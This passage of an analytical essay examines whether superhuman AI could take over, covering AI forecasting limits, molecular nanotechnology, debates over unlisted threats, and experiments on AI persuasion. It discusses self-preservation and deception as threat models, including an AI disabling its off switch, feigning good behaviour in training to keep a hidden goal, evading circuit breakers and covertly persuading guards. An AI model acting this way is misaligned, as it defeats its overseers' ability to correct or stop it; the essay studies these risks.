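AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They are now better than physics models at most routine forecasting, and they use far less computing. Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, reports that the AI model the US weather agency NOAA adopted in December 2025 uses 0.3% as much computing as the agency's physics model. But Lee also cites a May 2026 study in which a leading physics model consistently beat three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Such extremes are rare or absent in the past weather that AI models learn from.

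AI has modestly improved weather forecasting. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced an extra day of warning. According to ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026), the model's three-day cyclone forecasts are as reliable as older models' two-day ones, a gain that would normally take about a decade. In 2025 it helped forecasters predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. The authorities could warn people earlier, but they couldn't change the storm's path. On 4 December 2026 the European forecasting centre ECMWF announced, in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), its first machine-learning model for experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Forecasts at that range usually give the odds of an unusually warm or wet week rather than predict whether it will rain on a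 given afternoon.

Vonich and Hakim's own experiment suggests the two-week limit may not be firm. They took GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 until each forecast fitted the weather that followed. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of forecasts, adjusted over a longer period, some skill lasted for about 33 days. So GraphCast can forecast a month ahead from certain starting conditions close to the measured ones.

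However, Vonich and Hakim had to know the later weather to find these starting conditions, and nobody yet knows how to find them in time to use them. Part of the adjustment also probably corrected GraphCast's own faults, because the same starting conditions reduced the errors of a different AI model by at most 21%. And GraphCast's grid was too coarse to show the small disturbances that worried Lorenz.

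### Four times the horizon

In a comment on XiXiDu's primer, Dmytry applied similar reasoning to computing power. Suppose that the number of calculations *C* in a forecast grows exponentially with its length *T*, as *C* = e^(*bT*). Raising *C* to the fourth power gives e^(4*bT*), which is enough for a forecast only four times as long. If a ten-day forecast took 10^18 calculations, a 40-day forecast would take 10^72, and the Earth has only about 10^50 atoms. Dmytry concluded that a superhuman AI would not even be "a very impressive weather forecaster".

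Another commenter replied that an AI might find better algorithms. Dmytry answered that no algorithm can overcome the growth of errors. Both have turned out to be partly right, since AI can now forecast the weather with hundreds of times less computation, but only a little further ahead. Still, forecasting four times as far ahead as an enemy, such as 40 days instead of ten, would be a very big advantage in most conflicts.

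Dmytry expected an AI with this handicap to rely on rules of thumb, such as collecting information, keeping its options open and avoiding actions it can't undo. Since extermination can't be undone, he thought such an AI might be no more likely to destroy humanity than people are. But an AI can keep its options open by taking away other people's, for example by disabling its off switch. This is the instrumental convergence thesis again, and it doesn't depend on the AI making long-range forecasts.

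### Long plans in human affairs

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman extend the argument from weather to strategy. They accept that AI will surpass people at many tasks, including hacking and software engineering, but they think extra intelligence soon stops helping with long-term planning. They argue that the further ahead anyone looks, the closer the best forecast comes to a simple rule of thumb, and that a bounded amount of skill is enough to apply it. They cite the advice of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, to work on questions in a "Goldilocks zone", neither easy nor hopeless.

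Barak and Edelman imagine two ways a company could use AI. An AI adviser suggests decisions and explains how each would improve something measurable, such as market share. An AI chief executive follows a strategy too intricate to explain, so the board has to trust it blindly, like a chess player told to sacrifice the queen because of a million branching lines. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work in the real world. They also argue that an AI with long-term goals should be compared with humans who have powerful short-term AI systems. If the long-term planner has no great advantage over those humans, it can't take control from them.

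Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers is weaker. In Swedish army entrance tests, men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors scored about 1.2. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that long-range jobs need less raw intelligence. But in the same data, future heads of the smallest companies scored only 0.4 and those of medium-sized ones 0.6, so scores rise with the number of people to manage. Differences among Swedish executives also can't show what a mind far outside the human range would do.

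A reader of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* objected that an AI has to find only one brilliant long-term strategy, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that none exists. Another reply, in the essay's forum discussion, was that they neglect other routes to losing control. An AI that happened to acquire a long-term goal in training could do its short-term tasks well so that training would not change the goal, which would require patience more than foresight. A takeover might also consist largely of short-term tasks, such as breaking into computers, at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel.

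In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many human activities have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that people already perform close to that limit. They made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

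Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. If an event has a true chance *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Skill can reduce only the first term. With *q* at 0.7, someone who says 0.6 can expect a score of 0.22, and a perfect forecaster can expect 0.21. But *q* depends on what a forecaster can find out. A careful reader of polls may give a candidate a 70% chance of winning, while someone who has seen the early ballots may give the same candidate 95%. So nobody knows how large the irreducible error is until there is a better forecaster.

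Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. They expect AI to become ever more capable, but they think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power. Their methods include giving each system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that halt it at a preset threshold. A circuit breaker can stop threats its designer never imagined, provided the machine can't get round it. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic that circuit breakers will hold, partly because they don't expect AI to be much more capable than people who use AI.

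### AI against the best human forecasters

Tetlock and his colleagues called the people with the best records in their forecasting tournaments "superforecasters". The Forecasting Research Institute compares superforecasters with AI on a continuing test called ForecastBench. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best AI score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, and that superforecasters still led by 0.017. The institute expected AI systems to catch up around November 2026. By July, several systems had scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

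Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone, although forecasters do better in teams. It added that AI systems may be copying the prediction-market prices they are shown, as GPT-4.5 had done almost exactly. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten the prices they were shown.

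Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests with live human opponents. On 5 September 2026 an AI won its seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus also matches a team of the ten best bots against ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question, where 0 would be a tie and a negative score means that the humans won:

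| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

AI has caught up with the best human forecasters, but it hasn't far surpassed them as it did in chess. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. On forecasting, that is premature, because AI has been nearly equal to the professionals for only a few months. Irreducible error will look like a good explanation if AI stays level with them for several years, but not if it pulls ahead.

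An AI that only matches human forecasters' accuracy still changes what an agent can do, because it is faster and cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, a prediction from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company's takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. An organisation could therefore get an expert-level forecast for every minor decision it makes.

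But controlling events requires a harder kind of forecast, because a planner has to predict what would happen under each option. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that a test about a year earlier found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions, and that experts still rated them below top superforecasters in November 2026. Nobody has tested good AI forecasters over periods of years either. Forecasters have also done badly on AI itself. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

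### Acting without long forecasts

An agent that can observe a system and correct its course doesn't need to predict far ahead. If errors double every two days, an uncorrected one grows about a billionfold in 60 days. If the agent checks once a day and brings the error back to its original size, it never grows by more than about 41%. Chaos can also reduce the effort needed for control, because small pushes have large effects. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system close to a chosen repeating path.

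This works only for an agent that can influence events and survive its mistakes. Jamaica's forecasters could observe the hurricane but had no way to change its course. An AI secretly preparing to seize power might not get the chance to correct a mistake that exposed it.

An agent can also arrange things so that it needs to predict less. A farmer with a greenhouse has much less need of a rain forecast, and an AI with copies in 50 countries has much less need to know which country will have a power cut. Destruction can also make the future easier to predict. How a town will develop over the next century is much easier to forecast if everyone in it is dead. An AI that wanted to get rid of people could therefore be fairly sure of the long-term result without a long-term forecast, if it could succeed in the short term.

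Rivals face the same chaos, so the winner needs only to forecast slightly better than they do. A gambler whose forecasts are right 55% of the time, and who stakes a tenth of their money on each at even odds, will typically have about 150 times as much money after 1,000 bets. Hindustan Times reports that one developer of AI forecasters turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it is weak evidence of what most such developers earn. Such growth stops when nobody will take the other side of the bet.

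Takahashi adds that to dominate others, an agent must predict further ahead than the time its rivals need to respond. Against a government that takes three weeks to make a decision, a reliable four-week forecast of its actions might be enough, even if chaos made longer forecasts impossible. A government with its own AI systems might respond in hours. An attacker would then need a shorter forecast but would also have far less time to act.

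## Molecular nanotechnology and threats nobody has listed

An agent with a good plan and a good forecast still has to act on the physical world. Defenders of the asymmetry argument have usually illustrated this step with molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would build things atom by atom.

### Drexler's factories

The engineer Eric Drexler made molecular nanotechnology famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out designs in a doctoral thesis in 1991. Chemists normally mix molecules and let them collide at random until enough react in the right way. Drexler proposed that mechanical arms a few millionths of a millimetre across could hold each molecule and press it into place.

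The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who took up the idea in the early 2000s, describes the goal as a machine that might fit on a desktop. It would take in a simple feedstock such as natural gas and make products from diamond-like material, and it could also build another nanofactory. If one gram of such machinery doubled every day, it would grow to 2^40 grams, or about a million tonnes, after 40 days.

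The gut bacterium *E. coli* can already grow like this. It can double every 20 minutes, and at that rate the descendants of one cell would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. This never happens because the bacteria run out of food. Nanofactories would also need raw material, energy and a way to get rid of heat, so a short doubling time alone doesn't make them unstoppable.

Umbrello and Baum (2018) write in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that manufacturing with atomic precision does not exist and may not be feasible, but could dramatically affect society if it proves feasible.

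### Why Yudkowsky chose this example

Yudkowsky (2008) gave nanotechnology a large part in his chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press) because of its speed. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds, and human hands would hardly seem to move. Such a mind would want a faster way to act, and molecular machines could work very fast because they are so small.

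Yudkowsky sketched a route in which the AI sends designs to commercial laboratories and gets help from someone who doesn't know what they are making. The result is a crude first machine, which builds better ones. In "AGI Ruin" (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he used the same route and called it a lower bound. He was claiming that a sufficiently intelligent AI could do at least this much, not predicting that it would use nanotechnology. Showing that the route fails would therefore refute the bound, but other routes might still be open.

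Yudkowsky adds that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding. They stopped asking after 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 began predicting most protein shapes accurately. Those critics had been wrong about which step was too hard. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures determined in laboratories over half a century, so it is a poor example of thought replacing experiment.

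### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, raised two objections to Drexler's robotic arms in 2001. Their fingers would be made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for enough of them around a single reaction, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes in living cells work without them.

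Smalley took up the point about enzymes when he and Drexler debated in print in 2003. The forum post *grey goo is unlikely* quotes his argument that controlling a reaction takes "something very much like an enzyme". Enzymes generally work in water, so Smalley asked what such a machine could make that a cell can't. Drexler answered that his factories would be dry and contain no enzymes. Neither man could settle the matter by argument. Cells prove that molecular machinery can copy itself, but not that a dry factory made of diamond could.

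Experiments have gone badly for the diamond version. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a computational physicist and blogger, reviews the record and closely examines one of the Nanofactory Collaboration's simulations, in which a tip sets a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and withdraws. Nothing can grip an object by friction at that scale, so the tip has to bond to its cargo and then break the bond. titotal compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and tearing your hand away. Leaving the pair behind takes more energy than pulling it off again. The step failed in four out of five runs with a germanium tip and in every run with a silicon tip. The group later reported that the germanium tip worked reliably in a better simulation, a result titotal finds odd.

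Only one experimental team joined the project. Its leader, the physicist Philip Moriarty, told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced a few blurred images of the surface. The team did better after moving to silicon, where it built a tiny mechanical switch. Yudkowsky had expected nanofactories by 2010 when he wrote in 1999, and the collaboration had hoped to have them on sale by 2030. At the current pace, titotal guesses they are at least 60 years away, if they are possible.

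Nanotechnology has a better record when it is closer to biology, with devices that resemble Smalley's enzymes more than Drexler's factories. Chemists have made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, moves it and lets go when they change the acidity of the solution. One team used a robot made of folded DNA against tumours in mice.

*For FAI* is a LessWrong discussion of whether nanotechnology is a good example to use. In it, someone who designs new arrangements of atoms for a living doubted that people fail at this work only because they aren't smart enough, and compared it to building a Lego model by shaking the box while blindfolded.

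Kokotajlo, who wrote about the conquistadors, replied to titotal that the human record is weak evidence of what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He guessed there was a 50% chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only a 5% chance that it would use diamond-like materials. titotal thought that an AI working in secret would have to go at the pace of human laboratory staff if it relied on them, and would need people to build an automated laboratory before it could replace them. Kokotajlo answered that he wasn't assuming secrecy, and that with an obedient nation's help the AIs might have their laboratory in a year or two.

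But an AI that commands an obedient nation is already very powerful. Nanotechnology might explain how it defeated the other nations, but not how it gained control of the first one.

### Intelligence without the tool

In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, Kruel raised the question of enabling technologies as an uncertainty for the Singularity Institute to address, not as a refutation, but it becomes a serious objection when developed further. Whether advanced nanotechnology is possible depends on chemistry, not on how many plans an agent can think of, and if it is possible, it is dangerous in human hands too. This defeats the simplest form of premise 5, in which an agent's power grows just because it can conceive of more actions.

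The objection is weaker against a more careful version of the argument. People invented every enabling technology by using earlier ones, and an AI would start with all of today's tools, including computer networks, robots, laboratories and weapons. The threat then depends on how quickly extra intelligence can turn those tools into better ones.

A commenter under Kruel's post conjectured that the speed-up would be much smaller than people there expected, and that a mind 100,000 times as fast as ours would achieve little more than one 100 times as fast. A simple formula shows when this is true. Suppose that waiting for experiments takes up a share *s* of a research project and thinking takes up the rest. If an AI thinks *k* times as fast as people do, it finishes the project

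1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times as fast. With *s* at 20%, a *k* of 100 gives a speed-up of 4.8, and a *k* of 100,000 gives 5.0. The commenter is right as long as *s* stays fixed. A clever enough researcher might reduce it, though, by choosing better experiments or running many at once.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, listed such limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and asks what would still hold them back. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where even clever theorists can't choose between theories without a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and clinical trials slow things down. Finally, no amount of intelligence can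 break the laws of physics.

Amodei expects these limits to constrain the machines heavily at first, then less as the machines find ways around all but the last. His best evidence is that some discoveries came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used to edit genes. Amodei thinks that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

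Human institutions would limit a hostile AI differently. Amodei points out that an AI with good values wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get results faster. An AI without those values could skip the clinical trials, but it would have to fight the people who enforce the rules or hide from them, and hiding would slow it down.

In *Dario Amodei: Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader asked how anybody could be confident that most of these bottlenecks couldn't be got round with more intellectual labour than civilization has ever spent on any topic. Another suggested that nanotechnology would speed up the experiments, or human-like robots if nanotechnology failed. Nanotechnology is a circular answer to Kruel, because the AI would need experiments to develop it, but robots are a better answer because they already exist.

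The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that experiments are unavoidable where the facts depend on history. Nobody could deduce from physics alone that human bodies use DNA, for example. But where an accurate theory exists, theory and simulation can achieve a lot, as they did in the design of the first atomic bombs. By this rule, nanotechnology is a mixed case. Physicists know the equations that govern atoms, but titotal notes that these equations are far too hard to solve exactly, and that good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

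### Protein designs and novices in a laboratory

Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (December 2025) noted that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics because biology depends on laboratory work. Two results from 2026 show how much laboratory work remains after an AI has supplied the ideas.

The first is about designing proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how a general-purpose model, GPT-6.2, designed small proteins to attach to five targets, some involved in cancer or immune disease. The model wrote code that generated their shapes. A specialised program then proposed amino-acid chains that would fold into those shapes, and other programs helped choose which candidates to make. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), the research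 company Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 and another for only one.

A laboratory can tolerate an 89% failure rate if it can test many candidates at once. If each candidate has an independent 10.9% chance of success, testing 20 gives a 90% chance that at least one will work. Thinking has greatly narrowed the search here, but the candidates still have to be tested.

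Binding to a target is also only an early step toward a useful drug, and a machine is further off still. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect the models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. OpenAI cites as evidence against this two very different sequences that its model proposed for one new shape, both of which showed signs of binding.

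The second result comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time. Nobody taught either group the techniques. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

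The AI models did help a little. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step than in the other group. A pooled analysis estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

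Those models are now old. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that a model from June 2026 beat all its predecessors on three of four tests of biological knowledge. The 2025 models already outscored experts on such tests but still made little difference in the lab, so the new scores don't show how novices would do with the newer model.

The trial is also a better test of whether an AI could train beginners than of whether it could use hired experts. Onava's staff already knew how to make and test proteins, so the machine only had to supply designs. An AI trying to get physical results would do better to hire such people than to train beginners, and its main problem would then be getting them to cooperate.

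### The argument about unlisted threats

In December 2010 Kruel argued at length on LessWrong with Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk. Kruel had gone through several ways an AI might defeat humanity, such as nanotechnology and cyberwar, and found reasons to doubt each one. Sotala objected that checking a few scenarios and then declaring the risk assessed is like securing a computer by patching holes as people report them, without ever installing a firewall.

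Sotala asked Kruel to imagine a world in which a car had killed Drexler before he thought of nanotechnology. People there might consider only cyberwar, see that humans can do that too, and conclude that AI was no great threat. They would be wrong because their method can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. A chimpanzee could make the same mistake about humans. Sotala therefore wanted to assess the power of intelligence itself by what has happened when more intelligent beings met less intelligent ones. He concluded that superhuman AI is the greatest threat to human survival, because people by definition cannot work out how to stop it once it is out of control.

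Kruel replied that unknown dangers need some limit. Otherwise, he said, one could claim that aliens exist and, whenever somebody failed to find any, say that they must be hiding. If an AI that can't use nanotechnology is supposed to use something nobody has thought of, he asked, would that be magic?

Sotala agreed that superintelligent aliens might well destroy us by unknown means, but said there is no reason to expect them soon, whereas progress in computing and neuroscience gives a reason to expect AI. Kruel said that this missed his point. He argued that if ruling out many routes never makes an AI less dangerous, because it might always find another, the same reasoning could "undermine any evidence to the contrary".

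"Not quite," Sotala answered. If critics showed that superior intelligence gave no particular advantage in any of the proposed routes, and he couldn't find a single example where it did, that would be evidence that intelligence doesn't bring much power. But he thought the examples so far supported the opposite conclusion. War with nanotechnology, biology or computers is a technological arms race, in which the more intelligent side has a decisive advantage. Hacking mostly takes intelligence and patience, and an AI could have far more of both than any human.

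A little probability shows where the two men really differ. Suppose that you start at 50% on whether a superintelligence could find some way to defeat humanity, and that critics then examine ten proposed routes and reject them all. If it couldn't win, say that each route had a 99% chance of being rejected. If it could, the figure depends on how good people are at listing routes:

| Chance of rejecting each listed route if the AI could win | Your probability after ten rejections |
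|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 40% |
| 99% | 50% |

In the last row, people's lists are worthless and no number of refutations matters. Kruel feared this position, and Sotala's final answer rules it out. Kruel's own argument depends on something like the first row, but he gave no reason to think that people's lists are that good.

The historical evidence doesn't favour either row. Nobody in 1890 could have listed nuclear weapons, because nobody had discovered radioactivity. But H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, 31 years before anyone used one. Sotala's example of a world without Drexler is awkward for his argument, because people there would have overlooked a threat that still doesn't exist.

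His comparison with firewalls also weakens his conclusion. A firewall can block attacks that nobody has listed, and a laboratory can do the same by checking its customers and refusing to make anything it can't identify. A superintelligence might get past such precautions, but that isn't true by definition and needs an argument.

Kruel ended by saying that people vastly overestimate the power of intelligence, and that plenty of "dumb risks" could wipe out humanity without it. The reply was that the armies of 2000 could easily crush those of 1800, though people had not become more intelligent, so an AI that merely thought much faster could pull ahead in the same way. But those two centuries also included experiments, factories and wars. A computer can do that much thinking in a few days, but building the factories would take longer.

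### Nielsen's paradoxes

Sotala said what evidence would change his mind, but Nielsen thinks good evidence about superintelligence is hard to get in either direction. Nielsen gives three reasons, which he calls persuasion paradoxes.

The most convincing case for the danger would be a detailed route to human extinction, but anyone who published one would create the danger. Nielsen therefore thinks people should be glad when such arguments stay vague. This is a good reason not to publish a route, but silence isn't evidence that one exists, because outsiders can't tell a person who is hiding a workable route from a person who doesn't have one.

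The second paradox is that a strong enough warning tends to prevent the disaster it predicts. If physicists in the early 1940s had proved that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build the bomb. So if no disaster follows a warning, we can't tell from that whether the warning was wrong or people heeded it.

Finally, Nielsen says that any route people can describe in detail doesn't, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. This explains why critics find only the vague scenarios impressive. But it is too strong as a definition, because a plan that people can describe might still take superhuman ability to carry out. Drexler described nanofactories at length, and nobody has managed the first step.

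To avoid the paradoxes, Nielsen first leaves AI out and asks whether a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way to destroy the world, is physically possible. If it is, he then asks whether a superintelligence could find it. He finds both possibilities worrying, but admits that human knowledge is so far from complete that even a superintelligence might miss such a recipe for a long time.

In one of his examples, cyanobacteria that had evolved a new kind of photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, which probably poisoned much of the other life on Earth. They were microscopic, copied themselves and ran on sunlight, much like the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario. Small replicators can therefore transform a planet without any intelligence, although these took millions of years.

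## Persuading people

An agent that can talk people into helping it doesn't need nanofactories or any other new technology, since its helpers can already do physical work, spend money and get into locked places. Persuasion is also one of the few routes to power where researchers have compared AI systems with highly skilled humans.

### Cognitive superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. *Superintelligence 8* explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. Being able to out-argue any single person would therefore not be enough for the social manipulation superpower. The AI would have to outdo all the world's campaigns,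 advertisers and preachers combined, including those who use AI.

Bostrom thinks an AI might not need to start with all six, because one can lead to the others. An AI that was very good at AI research, for example, could give itself social skills. A commenter on the reading guide noted that a very persuasive AI could also get human researchers to improve it. But those researchers would work at human speed, so an AI that began with persuasion alone might take years to acquire the rest, and it would have to keep its helpers on its side throughout.

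Another commenter couldn't imagine what superhuman social manipulation would look like. Someone suggested the stage mentalist Derren Brown as an example, and someone else answered that he does magic tricks. The most concrete proposal was an AI that studies a person's internet activity and works out what to tell them to get its way. If that is right, AI should beat the best human persuaders, largely because it tailors its message to each person.

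### Debaters and canvassers

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than the best humans, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each person rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, such as keeping the monarchy. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

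The human persuaders were well prepared. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The "selected laypeople" were roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament.

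| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For their coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then used about 50% more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Nobody in the first two experiments matched the AI's average. The best individual, a coached debater, was 4 points below it.

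In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.4p compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI increased it by 17.2p. A November revision of the paper gives the figures as 6.6p and 21.3p. Some months later, the researchers offered people another £1 and no longer detected an effect on giving. The changes in opinion had also faded substantially, whether a human or an AI had caused them.

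The AI's lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over random laypeople, so the gap is wide by the standard of human skill. But the AI shifted people by only about 13 points on average, enough to move someone from 40 to just past the middle of the scale. A gap like the one between a world champion and a random member of the public would decide every game of chess, but in these conversations it made a difference of less than 4 points, which suggests that the result depends much more on the listener than on the speaker.

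### Information and tailoring

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short replies at human speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims very closely predicted how much people's views shifted.

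So the AI seems to have won by saying more in the same time, which is another example of Vinge's weak superhumanity. A debater could apparently have thought of any of its arguments. The donation experiment is less clear, because people rated the AI above the canvassers on everything from facts to emotional appeal.

Adding claims brings diminishing returns. Roughly tripling them, from 12 to 37, added about 4 points. If every further tripling did the same, a shift of 30 points would take about 3,000 claims, or more than three a second for 14 minutes, which is faster than anyone can read. This extrapolation is crude, and a smarter persuader might choose better claims instead of making more of them. But it suggests that speed alone won't make AI much more persuasive.

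*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade people on hundreds of political issues. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), by a researcher who studies the social effects of AI, summarises the results. The average shift in opinion was about 10 points, and personalising the arguments "did not do very much". Including more facts made the models more persuasive, and training a model specifically to persuade helped more than making it bigger. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added only about 1.6 points.

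An earlier experiment (Hackenburg and others, 2025) compared single messages from 24 models. The largest models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones, and most of the benefit of size came from writing coherently and staying on topic. Skill can make more difference in conversation, which *The Levers* found to be 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message. Models of the same generation also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with campaign advertisements in experiments on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements overall, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

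AI may still be getting more persuasive. The 13 points in the 2026 experiments are more than the 10 in *The Levers*, although the topics and instructions also differed. But persuasion has improved slowly with model size, and some of the improvement came with a loss of accuracy. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* mentions a study in *Science* which found that chatbots' claims become less accurate the harder they try to persuade. People who check the claims therefore have a way to resist.

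Opinions are also an imperfect guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both opinions and actions, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that an AI's effects on the two can be uncorrelated. Conversations full of facts were less effective at getting people to act. Actions matter more to an AI trying to gain power, since a guard who agrees with it but keeps the door locked doesn't help it.

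### Getting people to listen

People in these experiments agreed to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

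Eight weeks of secret argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If opinions follow a bell curve, the open conversation would move a person in the middle past about 14% of people, and the secret argument would move them past about 1%. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the open conversation's effect was equivalent to 21 percentage points and the secret argument's to 1 point. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open argument.

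But the secret chatbot had to wait for an opening, and someone who mostly asks about recipes gives it few. Covert influence can work much better when people are already asking for advice on the choice the AI is trying to influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using a search engine or a chat agent, without telling them that a fifth of the catalogue was sponsored. The agents were good at steering people to the sponsored books. But most people care less about which book they get than about their politics, and much less than a guard should care about letting out an AI.

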